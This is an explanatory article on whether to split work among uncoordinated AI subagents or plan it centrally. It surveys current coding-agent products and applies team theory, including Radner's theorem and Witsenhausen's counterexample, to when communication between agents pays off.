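# Splitting work among uncoordinated AI agents or planning it centrally

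## What does it mean to split work among AI agents or to plan it centrally?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search, a file editor or a command line, in a loop to pursue a task. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far, picks an action and receives the result, continuing until it determines that the task is finished. Many AI systems now consist of several agents, and their builders must choose how to organise them. A builder can divide the task among workers that never exchange messages, have one planner decide for all of them, or combine the two approaches to some degree. Economists and control theorists studied the same choice for human organisations and engineered systems decades before language models existed, in a field called team theory.

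Suppose a single agent has to write a report that requires reading ten sources of forty pages each. It reads them one after another, and everything it reads goes into its context window, the text that the model can use when it chooses its next step. After the tenth source, the window holds about four hundred pages, along with the agent's own notes and failed searches. A program around the model, called the scaffold, gives the model its text, runs the tools the model calls, and adds the results to the window. Because the window has a fixed size, the scaffold also cuts or condenses old material when space runs out.

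Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop as a function. The agent's history h records its past actions and their results. A decision function π takes the history and returns the next action, a = π(h). The environment then returns an observation o, and the pair (a, o) is added to the history. The notation is useful because it separates the information an agent has (h) from how it acts on that information (π). Ten copies of one model with the same instructions have the same π but different histories once they have read different sources.

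The other way to do the job is for the main agent to start ten more agents, one per source. Each of these is a subagent, an agent that another agent or a program starts to do one part of a task in its own context. Each subagent reads forty pages and sends back half a page. The main agent is the orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Its context now holds five pages instead of four hundred, which leaves plenty of room for thinking about the report, but it doesn't see what the subagents leave out. If a subagent omits a footnote because it looks unimportant within that one source, the orchestrator will probably never know to ask for it.

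### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared five ways of organising agents. They describe a system by its agents, their shared environment, a topology (which agents can message which) and an orchestration policy. The policy sets how the system merges the workers' outputs, whether the orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the work stops. The table applies the five arrangements to the ten-source report.

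| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages with whom | Who decides | The ten-source report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody, since there is only one agent | The one agent, at every step | One agent reads all ten sources and writes |
| Independent | Each worker sends its result to an aggregator; workers have no contact with each other | Each worker for itself; the aggregator only joins the outputs | Ten readers write up a source each, and a program puts the ten texts end to end |
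| Centralized | The orchestrator with each worker, over several rounds | The orchestrator divides the task and monitors progress; workers choose their own steps | A lead assigns the sources, sends one reader back for a missing table, then writes |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other, in rounds of debate | The group, by consensus | The readers circulate findings, dispute them and converge on a text |
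| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each worker, plus limited exchange among workers | The orchestrator, while workers also adjust to each other | A lead assigns the sources, and two readers whose sources overlap compare notes directly |

In the independent arrangement, the aggregator only concatenates the agents' answers, without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues designed it this way so that any difference from the single agent would come from parallel work alone and not from a final check for errors. Commercial systems, though, usually have a capable model read the results. The broader term "uncoordinated subagents" covers both cases, because in each the workers exchange no messages while they work and their results are brought together only after they finish.

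The arrangements also differ in how fast the number of calls to the model grows. If each agent takes up to k steps, a single agent makes on the order of k calls, n independent workers make nk, and a centralized system with r rounds makes rnk. Ten workers taking twenty steps each make about 200 calls independently and 600 in a centralized system with three rounds, not counting the orchestrator's own calls. To keep the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same total budget, so each agent in a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone. They found that the best arrangement varies a great deal with the task.

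### Rules, messages and decisions

People use "coordination" for at least three different things, and a lot of confusion about multi-agent systems comes from failing to distinguish them. Kim and colleagues separate two of them, using "communication" for passing messages between agents and "coordination" for the strategic direction of what the agents do. In their centralized arrangement, the orchestrator directs the agents by dividing the task and watching progress, while messages carry findings back and forth. In a debate among equals, the agents use the same messages to share findings and to direct the work.

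That still leaves out whatever the designer decided before any agent started. Suppose the designer tells the ten readers to give all amounts in 2025 dollars, cite the page for every figure, and leave the history of the field to whoever has source one. The readers then work without communicating, and nobody directs them. Their ten half-pages still fit together because one person wrote the instructions with all ten readers in mind. Each instruction is part of a decision rule, a mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. A rule can be elaborate ("if your source contradicts the official statistics, report both numbers and the reason for the gap") and still need no message at run time.

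So agents can be well coordinated without communicating if someone designed their rules jointly. They can also communicate constantly while following instructions that nobody thought through.

Google's coding environment Antigravity has a working example of coordination by rule. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), a German trade-press article, describes the "Rewrite" pattern in the environment's /teamwork feature, which is used for moving large bodies of code. Work on a module starts only once the modules it depends on compile, and the system checks the result against the original, unaltered test suite. Because of this ordering rule, an agent starting on a module can rely on the modules beneath it without asking other agents about them.

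Central planning, in the strict sense that team theory requires, means that one decision-maker receives the relevant information and chooses every worker's actions. This is a stricter condition than "centralized" in the table implies. The orchestrator with ten readers does not meet it. The orchestrator decides who reads what, but each reader decides which tables to copy and which caveats to drop, based on forty pages that the orchestrator never sees. Among the five arrangements, the single agent is closest to a central planner, because it has all ten sources in one history and takes every step itself. A comparison between one agent and a team with a lead is therefore a comparison between central planning and a partial split.

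### Three settings

Most people encounter this choice in agent scaffolds, where a company wraps a model in a program that can start subagents. The program's designer or the model itself decides how to divide the work. In 2025, designers mostly did this by hand. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of Claude Research, a product of the AI company Anthropic. Its prompts named fixed roles, such as a search subagent and a citations subagent, and specified how many agents to start. Epoch AI expected such hard-coding to fade as companies trained models to decide for themselves how many subagents to start and how to divide a task. The purpose of splitting work in a scaffold is to read more text, reduce waiting and keep the main context clear.

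Factored cognition, an idea from AI alignment research in the late 2010s, is a method of answering a hard question by splitting it into many small ones and giving each to a worker with limited context. For example, "Do these ten sources support the policy?" breaks down into questions such as "Does source four have a control group?", and those into smaller ones, until each is easy to answer and (proponents hope) easy to check. A scaffold designer might drop subagents as soon as one context window could hold everything, but someone interested in factored cognition may still want small pieces because a person can inspect them.

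A swarm is many agents working on one goal at the same time, with or without a shared channel. Swarms can be large, like the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI put on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. The agents can also all attempt the same task, as several instances do in Grok 4 Heavy, one of Epoch AI's examples. Swarms mainly add scale to the question, since a channel that works well for five agents may be useless for five thousand.

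### Subagents and swarms in current products

By March 2026, subagents were a widely supported pattern in coding agents, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools. The makers' documentation shows that the details differ a lot between products, and some have changed within the year.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has the longest menu. According to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, a user can choose among four approaches:

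- Subagents do a side task inside one session, each in its own context, and return a summary to the conversation that started them.
- Agent view lets a person hand off several unrelated tasks and check on them later. The sessions report only to that person, who is in effect the orchestrator.
- Agent teams are groups of sessions under a lead, with direct messages between members and, in most setups, a shared task list.
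- Dynamic workflows put the plan into a script, which runs many subagents and cross-checks their findings. The order of work is then a rule fixed in advance and no longer something the model decides turn by turn.

What a subagent knows at the start depends on how it was created. An ordinary subagent starts with its own instructions, to which Anthropic adds only basic details such as the working directory. A "forked" subagent inherits the whole conversation so far. Forked subagents therefore share a history before they diverge, while ordinary ones have little in common beyond what the orchestrator remembered to write down for them.

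Claude Code subagents can message each other in some cases. Anthropic's introductory guide, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, says they report to the main conversation and cannot talk to one another, but the newer *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* says they can message each other if Claude named them when it started them. If a user has also switched on agent teams, which Anthropic labels experimental and leaves off by default, a subagent that Claude names in an interactive session normally launches as a full team member. A team can therefore form without anyone asking for one. A user who believes ten subagents are reading independently may have ten that exchange messages, and that arrangement can fail in different ways.

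The lead of an agent team also has less authority than its title suggests. It creates tasks and can assign them, but members can also claim the next free task themselves. The software blocks any task whose prerequisites are unfinished, and it locks files so that two members cannot claim the same task at once. When a member that must plan before acting submits its plan, the software approves it automatically, without review by the lead. The member's edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts. By the table's definitions this is a hybrid, but fixed rules handle much of the coordination that a lead might be expected to do.

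OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can delegate work to subagents. OpenAI's *Subagents* says they help because useful information in a long conversation gets buried under logs and exploratory notes, and the model becomes less reliable as these build up. When that page was written in May 2026, Codex started subagents only if a user explicitly asked. Codex may now also delegate when a project's instructions call for it, and at Ultra, the highest setting in ChatGPT Work, ChatGPT can hand suitable work to subagents on its own initiative. At the lower settings, a user who wants parallel work still has to request it. These changes are a step in the direction Epoch AI predicted, in which the model rather than the person decides when to split work.

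Google has separate commands for different styles of multi-agent work. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, from 13 November 2026, presents /teamwork as a multi-agent system for open problems in mathematics, chemistry and engineering. According to KIberblick, several agents try solutions in parallel, each with only the files and tools its part requires, and automatic checkers test which solutions work. A checker may be a test suite, a simulator or a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a newer command, still a preview, in which a group of named agents splits a task and coordinates on a shared message board while a verifier checks the work. The board lets every agent communicate with every other, as in the decentralized arrangement, but /swarm adds the verifier.

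Anthropic and OpenAI also advise on when not to split work. Anthropic recommends a single session when each step needs the full output of the previous one, and for edits to the same file. OpenAI suggests starting with parallel agents for reading-heavy work and being more careful when several agents write code at once. These are sensible rules of thumb because the subtasks in these cases are coupled, meaning that the best action in one depends on what is done in another. The coupling is obvious when two agents edit the same file. It is much harder to spot when agents read different sources, and a term redefined on page 31 of one source changes which numbers another agent should extract from a different source.

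Three questions follow. When can workers decide separately without losing anything? When do couplings between subtasks make messages or a common planner necessary, and can anyone find those couplings before handing out the work? How does each way of organising the agents affect the people who oversee them, who may have to review one very long record of a single agent's work, or ten short ones and a summary?

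## When can agents that do not talk to each other still act optimally?

Well-designed instructions can coordinate ten readers who never exchange a message. Team theory is the mathematical study of how good such instructions can be and how much more the readers could achieve if they also talked to each other.

The economist Jacob Marschak started the field in the 1950s. A scientific theory of organisations seemed too big to build at once, so in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) he began with a very simple kind of organisation, the team. Radner and Marschak wrote up the mathematics in a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems* (1955), which became a journal article by the statistician Roy Radner in 1962. Their book *Economic Theory of Teams* followed in 1972. According to *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008), Marschak and Radner observed that people in an organisation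 control different actions, have different information and want different things. They argued that some of the interesting questions about organisations mainly concern actions and information, so they gave everyone in a team the same goal.

*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) points out a tension in economists' already large literature on decentralised planning. Economists wanted to decentralise because information is hard to move, but they designed procedures meant to reach an allocation as good as if all the information had been in one place. That goal makes sense only if moving information takes almost no effort. Marschak instead fixed how much each person could learn and asked how well the group could do within that limit.

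This version of the problem applies to machines at least as well as to people. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) imagine an engineer who must program a set of computers, linked by channels of limited capacity, to get the most out of the whole system. The engineer's task is nearly the same as writing prompts for subagents.

### The team problem

The state of the world, θ, is everything relevant that no agent controls, such as what the ten sources contain and which of them are wrong. It is random, and every agent knows its probability distribution. Agent i sees only an observation yᵢ = ηᵢ(θ), such as the forty pages of one source. The functions η₁, …, ηₙ together make up the information structure, which specifies what each agent knows when it acts. A decision rule γᵢ turns an observation into an action, aᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). All agents share a single payoff, u(a₁, …, aₙ,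 θ), which measures how well the whole job turned out.

Before anyone observes anything, the designer chooses all the rules together to make the average payoff as large as possible:

V(γ₁, …, γₙ) = E[u(γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ), θ)]

Here E is the average over all possible states. The problem is difficult because γᵢ can depend only on yᵢ, a restriction Arrow calls informational feasibility. If the designer could make every action depend on all the observations, the problem would become central planning.

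Messages change the information structure. If reader four sends its findings to reader seven, y₇ grows to include them, and reader seven can follow rules that depend on them. Groves and Radner define the value of communication as the best average payoff with the messages minus the best average payoff without them. Both payoffs assume well-chosen rules, because comparing a communicating team with a silent team that has poorly chosen rules would overstate the value of communication.

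*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) applies this framework to language models. The prompt and retrieved documents that all agents see are a common signal. The result of a tool call or database query that only one agent makes is a private signal. Planners, workers and critics are all agents with decision rules. A new role improves the final decision only if it brings in new information, preserves information that would otherwise be lost, or adds a check that does not repeat the others. A critic that rereads the same context with the same model often does none of these.

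The results below are for static teams, which Ho and Chu (1972) define in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* as teams where no agent's observation depends on what another agent has done. The agents need not act at the same moment. Ten readers of ten fixed documents are a static team even if one finishes an hour before the rest, but two agents editing the same code are not, because each sees the other's edits.

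### Person-by-person and team optimality

A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set, however many agents change at once, has a higher V. It is person-by-person optimal if no single agent can raise V by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. In symbols, person-by-person optimality requires

V(γ₁, …, γᵢ, …, γₙ) ≥ V(γ₁, …, γ′ᵢ, …, γₙ)

for every agent i and every alternative rule γ′ᵢ. Game theorists will recognise a Nash equilibrium in which all the players happen to have the same payoff. Every team-optimal set of rules is also person-by-person optimal, but as Ho and Chu stress, the reverse does not follow.

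The weaker condition is popular because it is much easier to check. Once the other agents' rules are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary problem with one decision-maker. A common way of improving agent systems also leads to this condition. A developer rewrites one subagent's prompt, keeps the change if the overall score goes up, and moves on to the next subagent. When no single rewrite raises the score any more, the prompts are person-by-person optimal, at least among the rewrites the developer tried.

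Agents that do not talk to each other may do badly. Suppose two agents each extract half of a dataset about companies, and a program merges the halves. The agents can identify companies by name or by registration number. Names are ambiguous, so a table that uses them is worth 5, while one that uses registration numbers is worth 10. If the agents use different identifiers, the program can't merge the halves and the table is worth nothing.

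| | Agent 2 uses names | Agent 2 uses numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses names | 5 | 0 |
| Agent 1 uses numbers | 0 | 10 |

If both agents use names, either one would ruin the table by switching alone, and the payoff would fall from 5 to 0. Using names is therefore person-by-person optimal. The payoff rises to 10 only if both agents switch together, so a developer who tunes one prompt at a time will reject the switch because changing either prompt alone lowers the payoff.

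The failure comes from how the designer searched for the rules, not from the agents' lack of communication. Neither agent has any private information here, and one sentence in their shared instructions ("use registration numbers") gets them to 10 without any messages at run time.

### Radner's theorem

Radner found conditions under which this cannot happen, so that checking agents one at a time is enough. In Ui's restatement, they are:

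- For almost every state θ, the payoff u is concave and differentiable in the agents' actions.
- The average payoff V has an upper limit that no set of rules can exceed.
- The rules satisfy the first-order condition, meaning that for each agent, given what it has observed, the expected payoff has zero slope in its own action.
- V is locally finite at these rules, meaning that small enough changes to them leave the average payoff finite (leaving aside changes so extreme that they would give no finite average at full size).

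Rules that meet all four conditions are team-optimal. (Control engineers usually minimise a cost, so in their papers "concave" becomes "convex".)

A payoff is concave if a blend of two plans is always worth at least the corresponding blend of their payoffs. The company table's payoff is not concave. Suppose each agent labels a fraction p of the companies by number and the rest by name, choosing at random and independently of the other agent, and the table is worth 10p² + 5(1 − p)². At p = ½ it is worth 3.75, well below 7.5, the average for the two conventions. If both agents follow the same convention, either one lowers the table's worth by moving away from it alone. The agents can also get stuck between the conventions. If both use p = ⅓, neither can gain by changing its own fraction, though the table is worth only about 3.3.

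The reason the theorem works is fairly simple. Take rules γ that satisfy the conditions, and any rival set γ′. Move gradually from one to the other, so that at stage t (between 0 and 1) agent i takes the action

(1 − t)·γᵢ(yᵢ) + t·γ′ᵢ(yᵢ)

Each agent can carry out this blend without communicating, because both parts depend only on its own observation. Since u is smooth, the slope of the average payoff at t = 0 is the sum of n slopes, one for each agent changing its rule while the others keep theirs. Each of these is zero by the first-order condition. The average payoff is also concave in t, because an average of concave functions is concave, and a concave curve that starts flat can never rise. So when t reaches 1 and the team is fully using the rival rules, it has gained nothing. In the company table, the payoff along the same path from names to numbers first falls and then rises to 10, so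 it isn't concave.

Arrow uses a simple model to show that smoothness matters. Several managers each hold an uncertain supply of a different resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, so output equals the smallest contribution, and whatever a manager keeps back has a modest value elsewhere. Each manager knows only their own supply. Arrow shows that the best rule is for each manager to contribute all they have, up to a common ceiling.

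Suppose two managers each have a supply equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a unit kept back is worth 0.2. The best ceiling is 0.6, which gives an average payoff of 0.344. Managers who knew each other's supplies would average 0.4. But *any* common ceiling from 0 to 0.8 is person-by-person optimal. If both managers contribute nothing, the payoff is only 0.2, yet neither can improve it alone, because a lone contribution produces no output and loses 0.2 per unit. If both raise their contributions together, they gain 0.6 per unit. The payoff is concave, but it has a kink where the contributions are equal, so the slope of a joint change is not the sum of the separate slopes. Arrow avoids this problem by choosing one ceiling for everybody at once.

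In much agent work, the benefit of one agent's effort depends on how well the others do their parts. For example, a chain of evidence is only as strong as its weakest link, so an agent that checks its own link more carefully gains little if the neighbouring links stay weak.

The finiteness conditions matter less in practice. A job scored between 0 and 100 always has a finite average score, so it meets the local finiteness condition automatically. Ui calls this condition hard to verify, and *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes it as restrictive enough to make the theorem fail in some applications. Krainak, Speyer and Marcus relaxed it in 1982.

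A bigger obstacle for language-model agents is that many of their choices have no intermediate options. An agent can write a chapter that is 30% longer or run half as many searches, but it can't edit a file 30% of the way between two others. Radner's theorem applies most naturally to amounts, such as length, effort, budget or the threshold for reporting a doubt. For choices of format, vocabulary or architecture, a designer doesn't have the theorem's guarantee and needs to compare whole sets of instructions.

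### Two agents and one length limit

Even the best possible silent rules may fall short of what fully informed agents could do. An example with two agents shows how far. They write neighbouring chapters of a report, each from its own source. Let θᵢ be how much more valuable material than usual agent i's source contains, which is negative for a thin source. Let aᵢ be how far the agent goes above or below the standard chapter length. The payoff is

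u = 2θ₁a₁ + 2θ₂a₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂, with 0 ≤ q < 1

The terms with θ reward an agent for writing more when its source is rich. The other terms are costs, and they are easier to interpret after some regrouping:

a₁² + a₂² + 2q·a₁a₂ = (1 − q)(a₁² + a₂²) + q(a₁ + a₂)²

Each chapter's deviation from the standard length has weight 1 − q, and the total's deviation has weight q. So q measures how strongly the two chapters' lengths are coupled. At q = 0 they are uncoupled, and as q approaches 1, almost only the total length matters.

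The two θs are jointly normal with correlation r, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. If the sources cover the same eventful year, they will tend to be rich together and r will be high. Agent i sees only θᵢ.

Agent 1 knows θ₁ and knows which rule agent 2 follows, but it has to guess what agent 2 will do. The part of the payoff that it can affect is, on average,

2θ₁a₁ − a₁² − 2q·a₁·E[a₂ | θ₁]

where the last factor is the average of a₂ given θ₁. Setting the slope in a₁ to zero gives

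a₁ = θ₁ − q·E[a₂ | θ₁]

Agent 1 should therefore write as much as its source deserves, minus an allowance for what agent 2 will probably write. Agent 2's condition is the mirror image. Now try a rule of the form aᵢ = cθᵢ for both agents. With jointly normal variables of this kind, the best guess of θ₂ from θ₁ is rθ₁, so the condition becomes c = 1 − qrc. Solving for c gives the rule

aᵢ = θᵢ / (1 + qr)

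So far we know only that this rule is person-by-person optimal. The costs are a sum of squares with positive weights, so the payoff is concave, and it is also smooth. Ui, who solves a family of problems that includes this one, restates two further results of Radner's. Quadratic payoffs with constant weights, like these, always satisfy the finiteness conditions, and when the observations are jointly normal, the best rule is unique and linear. This rule is therefore optimal, and no other rule that works without communication, linear or not, does as well.

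To find its value, average the payoff term by term. The rewards come to 4c and the costs to 2c²(1 + qr), which equals 2c because c = 1/(1 + qr). What remains is 2c, so

value without communication = 2 / (1 + qr)

If both agents see both θs, neither has to guess. The conditions are then a₁ = θ₁ − q·a₂ and a₂ = θ₂ − q·a₁, and solving the pair gives a₁ = (θ₁ − qθ₂)/(1 − q²), with the mirror image for agent 2. The average payoff becomes

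value with full information = 2(1 − qr) / (1 − q²)

Subtracting one value from the other and dividing by the fully informed value gives the share lost by not communicating:

share lost = q²(1 − r²) / (1 − q²r²)

Two cases with q = 0.5 and r = 0 show where the loss comes from. When both sources are rich (θ₁ = θ₂ = 1), silent agents each go one unit over the standard length, and the payoff is 1. Informed agents would each go only two-thirds of a unit over and get 1.33. When one source is rich and the other thin (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1), silent agents go one unit over and one unit under, for a payoff of 3. Informed agents would go two units over and two under, moving more space from the thin chapter to the rich one, and get 4. Silent agents lose a quarter of the achievable payoff in both cases, because they write too much in the first and adjust their lengths too little in the second.

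The table gives the share lost for other values.

| Coupling q | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 76% | 45% | 0% |

Two agents lose nothing by not communicating along two edges of this table. At q = 0 their parts of the task don't interact, so neither needs to know what the other is doing, even if they have entirely different information. At r = 1 each agent can work out the other's observation from its own, so communicating would not help, however tightly their parts are coupled. There is a loss only when the parts are coupled and the agents have information they don't share.

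When the θs are independent, the share lost is q², where q is the coupling, so weak couplings cause little loss. A coupling of 0.1 loses 1%, and a coupling of 0.5 loses 25%. A designer who has divided a task into nearly separate parts can probably ignore the small dependences that remain.

The 81% at q = 0.9 is high because stronger coupling raises what informed agents can earn. With r = 0, silent agents earn 2 on average whatever q is, while informed agents earn 2.02 at q = 0.1 and about 10.5 at q = 0.9. When only the total length matters, informed agents can move a lot of space from one chapter to the other with almost no penalty. With one rich and one thin source, they would run one chapter ten units over and the other ten under. No real chapter can shrink that far, so in practice the silent agents would miss less.

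In the example, each agent also sees everything that bears on its own chapter, which is often not true in real tasks. Suppose the agent reading source three finds a notice retracting the data in source seven. The agent reading source seven needs to know this even if the two write-ups don't interact at all. Here a message is valuable even though the agents' actions aren't coupled, because one agent has information that the other needs.

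### What a message is worth

Messages between agents use time and tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and they take up space in the recipient's context.

Each percentage in the table is also a limit: communication is worthwhile only if it uses up less than that share of the agents' output. If exchanging findings uses up a fraction s of what the informed agents would otherwise achieve, they end up with (1 − s) times the fully informed value, which beats silence only if s is smaller than the share lost by staying silent. At q = 0.5 and r = 0, the two writers should talk if talking uses up less than a quarter of their output. At q = 0.1 the limit is 1%, and it is hard to imagine two agents staying below that when they have to write, read and think about each other's summaries.

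When the θs are independent, full communication raises the average payoff by 2q²/(1 − q²). If communicating also subtracts a fixed 0.1 from the payoff, which is 5% of the pair's payoff without communication, it is worthwhile only when q is above about 0.22.

Agents can get part of the benefit of communication without telling each other everything. Suppose only agent 1 reports, so that agent 2 sees both θs while agent 1 still sees only its own. With r = 0, the same method gives an average payoff of 1 + 1/(1 − q²). This improves on no communication by exactly half as much as a full exchange does. Agent 2 can adapt its chapter to agent 1's, and agent 1 can respond more strongly to its own θ because it knows that agent 2 will adapt.

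In larger teams, a few well-chosen messages can do even better than that. Groves and Radner study a firm whose resource manager divides a scarce input among many enterprises. In one arrangement, the manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the amount it wants. In their model, which has quadratic payoffs, this single exchange produces as much on average as having every enterprise send the manager complete information about its production. As the number of enterprises grows, the proportional gap between the single exchange and complete communication among everyone shrinks to zero. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, compare a firm in which only the resource manager has full information with one in which every process manager has it too, and find that the extra communication is worth approximately nothing in large teams. In both cases, the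 parts of the firm compete for one shared resource and are otherwise separate. A few messages would not be enough for a job in which every part affects every other part in its own way.

The designer can also change what the agents know at the start by choosing what to put in their prompts. Whether they should all get the same information depends on how their actions interact. Ui discusses a result by the economist Jacques Crémer, who compared a team whose members all receive the same imperfect signal with a team whose members each receive their own, equally imperfect one. The shared signal is better when more action by one member makes more action by another worthwhile, while separate signals are better when the members' actions substitute for each other. Agents that must agree on a style or an interpretation therefore gain from working from the same briefing, even if it is slightly wrong.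 Agents that share a length limit do better with separate sources of error, because a shared mistake would push them all over the limit.

### What the theory takes for granted

Team theory assumes that all agents share a common goal. Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, describes this as a simplification, and Groves and Radner explicitly leave aside how to get managers to follow the rules or report truthfully. With a common goal, free information can never lower the best achievable payoff, because the designer can always instruct the agents to ignore it. Ui points out that when people have different goals, more information can leave everyone worse off. Copies of one model working from one set of instructions look more like a team than most groups of employees do, though whether they really pursue the designer's goal is a question for human oversight.

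The theory also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. In Arrow's formulation, the designer has a probability distribution over everything uncertain and chooses the rules to do well on average under it. Nobody has such a distribution for the contents of ten sources, but a designer can estimate one from earlier jobs of the same kind, or make rough guesses at q and r. In the two-chapter example, a rough guess at r is good enough for deciding whether to allow messages, because at q = 0.5 the share lost only changes from 24.8% if r is 0.1 to 23.3% if r is 0.3. Errors about q are more serious. With r = 0, if the designer puts the coupling at 0.3 but it is really 0.5, the share lost is 25% instead of the expected 9%. A designer who has missed the coupling altogether won't think to consider whether to allow messages.

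Finally, the theory assumes unlimited reasoning. The designer has to search over all possible rules, and each rule is a function from observations to actions, which is much harder to optimise than a single number. The search is easy with normal variables and quadratic payoffs because the best rules are linear. However, *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Designers of agent systems therefore settle for rules that seem good, and some of the performance that a real system appears to lose from a lack of communication may actually be lost because the instructions are mediocre.

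The fully informed benchmark also assumes a decision-maker that makes the best possible use of everything it receives. Ao and colleagues rely on this assumption to prove that a network of agents that gains no new information from outside can never beat a central decision-maker with access to the same information. A language model with ten sources in its context may well use them worse than ten models with one source each. If so, the drawbacks of sharing information include the mistakes that the extra reading causes.

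## What changes when one agent's action alters what another agent sees?

Agents that write code can usually change what other agents read, unlike ten agents that each read a separate, fixed document. Suppose two subagents are merging the logs of two servers whose clocks are out of sync. A shared settings file holds a correction, in milliseconds, that the software adds to every timestamp from the second server. Subagent A edits this file, and subagent B reads it later.

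B's observation now depends on A's action as well as on the world. In the notation of team theory, y₂ = η₂(θ, a₁) instead of η₂(θ), which makes the team dynamic instead of static. A's edit changes both the correction and what B can learn. What B should conclude also depends on A's rule. For example, a stored value of 40 matches the latest measurement if A copies in every new one, but it could be off by up to 10 if A changes the number only when it is wrong by more than that.

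Radner's theorem covers only static teams. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen used an example with only two controllers and one number to show how much can go wrong in a dynamic team.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Control engineers already had a neat result for a single controller that remembers everything it has seen. If the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the noise Gaussian (normally distributed), the best rule is linear in the observations. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, problem. According to Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, it seemed natural to conjecture that linear rules would also be best for several controllers with different information. Witsenhausen's problem refutes this. With the settings file, it goes as follows:

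1. When A opens the file, the stored correction is wrong by x₀ milliseconds. This error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and A sees it exactly.
2. A changes the number by a₁, which leaves an error of x₁ = x₀ + a₁. Other code already relies on the old number, so the change costs k²a₁².
3. B cannot see x₁. It runs a test that returns y = x₁ + n, where n is normal noise with standard deviation 1.
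4. B subtracts a₂ at no cost, which leaves a final error of x₂ = x₁ − a₂. The team pays x₂² for it.

The two agents want to minimise the average total cost:

J = k²·E[a₁²] + E[x₂²]

A knows the number exactly but is penalized for changing it, while B can change it without penalty but sees it only with noise. Researchers usually test their methods at k = 0.2 and σ = 5, where the initial error is typically five times as large as B's noise.

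If A leaves the file alone, B has to estimate the error from its noisy test, and the cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615. If A removes the whole error, the cost is k²σ² = 1. A linear rule is a compromise in which A removes a fixed fraction of the error. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) shows that the best linear cost is exactly 0.96, which is hardly better than when A does nothing. A can achieve it by removing either about 4% or about 96% of the error.

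Witsenhausen's own rule for A instead sets any positive error to exactly +5 and any negative error to exactly −5. B's test then returns something near +5 or −5, and B can tell which value A set unless the noise exceeds five standard deviations. B subtracts that value, leaving almost no error. The total cost is about 0.404.

A's action leaves the average squared error unchanged, since x₀² and x₁² both average 25. A accepts a penalty for acting in order to make the error recognisable to B, which can then remove it without penalty. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, call this a signalling incentive, meaning that A chooses its action partly for its direct effect and partly to give B information.

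A can signal with smaller changes by using more than two levels, because it then moves the error only to the nearest level, though B will sometimes confuse neighbouring levels. Kron and colleagues found a rule with four levels on each side of zero, each slightly sloped instead of flat.

| A's rule | Cost of A's change | Cost of the final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the file alone | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
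| Remove the whole error | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove about 4% (best linear rule) | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.96 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Four levels on each side | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

Later improvements have been tiny. Mehmetoglu and colleagues added a fifth level and reached a cost of 0.166923. Tseng's *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* reports 0.166897, very close to the best controller on record. The best known nonlinear rules have about 17% of the cost of the best linear one.

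Several search methods have reached costs near 0.167, which suggests that the true minimum is not far below that, but proven bounds are much weaker. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), the lowest known cost was still 12.5 times a proven lower bound.

Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined when a linear rule is optimal. If σ is at most ½, a linear rule is optimal however small the penalty on A's changes. For larger σ, it is optimal only if k reaches a threshold. Their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98 when σ = 5, which corresponds to a penalty nearly a hundred times that in the standard test. They also prove that below the threshold, no optimal rule for A has a simple exact description. In particular, no staircase with a finite number of levels is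 exactly optimal, so all the rules in the table are approximations at best.

### Why tuning one agent at a time fails here

Radner's theorem doesn't help here, even though the cost is quadratic in the actions, because a change to A's rule also changes what B's test result means. Ho and Chu point out that the average cost of a dynamic team need not be convex in the rules, even when the cost is convex in the actions. For example, the two best linear rules, which remove 4% and 96% of the error, each have an average cost of 0.96. The rule halfway between them, which removes 50%, has an average cost of 1.11 even if B responds as well as it can.

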